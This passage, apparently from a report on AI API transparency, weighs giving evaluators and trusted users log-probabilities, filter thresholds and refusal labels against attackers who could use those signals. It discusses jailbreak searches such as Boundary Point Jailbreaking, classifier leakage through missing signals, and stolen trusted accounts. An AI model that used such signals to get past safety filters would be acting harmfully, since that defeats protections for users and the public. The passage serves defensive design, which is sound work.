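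*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists token probabilities and reasoning traces among the things outside evaluators may need for high-stakes questions. Evaluators often get only the public API, and the developer decides who gets more. Government institutes in the US and UK have had deeper access, as have METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models. Independent researchers without deeper access depend on what the public API returns, so they lose the most when a company removes a field from its responses.

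*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes several levels of access. At the most experimental level, companies would tell evaluators the thresholds of their safety filters. An evaluator could then see whether a harmful prompt had barely passed the filter or had passed by a wide margin, which would be a much more serious failure.

### Giving signals to some users

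A company can show a signal to some users and hide it from others. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes anonymous access to deliberately limited models, identity checks for stronger ones, and access to the most capable models only for vetted organisations. The proposal is about access to models, but a company could apply the same checks to log-probabilities and detailed refusals.

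OpenAI has run a programme of this kind for defensive security work since February 2026, when it published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. Verified members can use more capable and permissive models. According to OpenAI's help page, the models still refuse some of their requests, and members may not resell their access or pass it on to customers. Giving members answers that other users are refused is a larger concession than returning a few more numbers.

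OpenAI already limits log-probabilities to certain models and settings. A company could also limit them by topic and return them only when its safety classifier rates a prompt as harmless. The bank would still get log-probabilities, and most attackers would get none. But an attacker could treat their absence as a sign that the classifier had flagged the prompt, even when the service allowed it.

Rounding is another compromise that can suit some honest users well. If an API rounded every probability to the nearest five percentage points, the bank would still see 20% after one call. An attacker who raised the chance of "Certainly" from 0.1% to 1% would see 0% both times. Rounding would not stop an attacker whose first prompt gave "Certainly" a 10% chance. It would also probably hide the small shifts that Chauvin and colleagues use to detect a changed model. Labelling refusals by broad policy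 area is a similar compromise. The label "Biological harm" is enough for the pharmacy to find the leaflet, while a label for each rule would give an attacker much more information.

A company could also release some details later. The pharmacy would lose little if it learned the policy areas of its blocked requests from a log the next day. An attacker who needed that information to choose the next prompts could complete only one round of the search per day, although each round could include thousands of prompts.

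### Stolen and misused accounts

Special access makes some accounts much more valuable to thieves. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, points out that criminals can use compromised accounts to exploit their owners' trusted status, and that phishing kits and markets for stolen accounts make this easier. By the earlier estimate, an attacker using Boundary Point Jailbreaking would need 33,000 ordinary accounts under a ten-flag rule, but one stolen account that was exempt from bans could replace them all.

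The risk grows with the size of the programme. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, a programme with 100 members has about a 10% chance of at least one theft. With 10,000 members, a theft is almost certain, and the company should expect about ten.

OpenAI has responded by tightening its login rules. From June 2026, individual members who use its most capable and permissive cybersecurity models had to turn on stronger account protection. Individual members now also need a physical security key, and OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to comply. Security keys defend well against phishing, but they can't stop a verified member from misusing their access or running searches for someone else. They also add to the cost and paperwork for independent researchers, who already need a paid plan and an identity check.

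A cap on queries limits the damage in both cases. At 5,000 queries a day, a search of 660,000 would take 132 days, which gives the company time to notice it. The bank in the earlier example would need a much higher cap, but it doesn't need an exemption from bans. The company has to catch the search before it succeeds, because closing the account afterwards doesn't stop the attacker from using the finished prompt on ordinary accounts until the company fixes the weakness.
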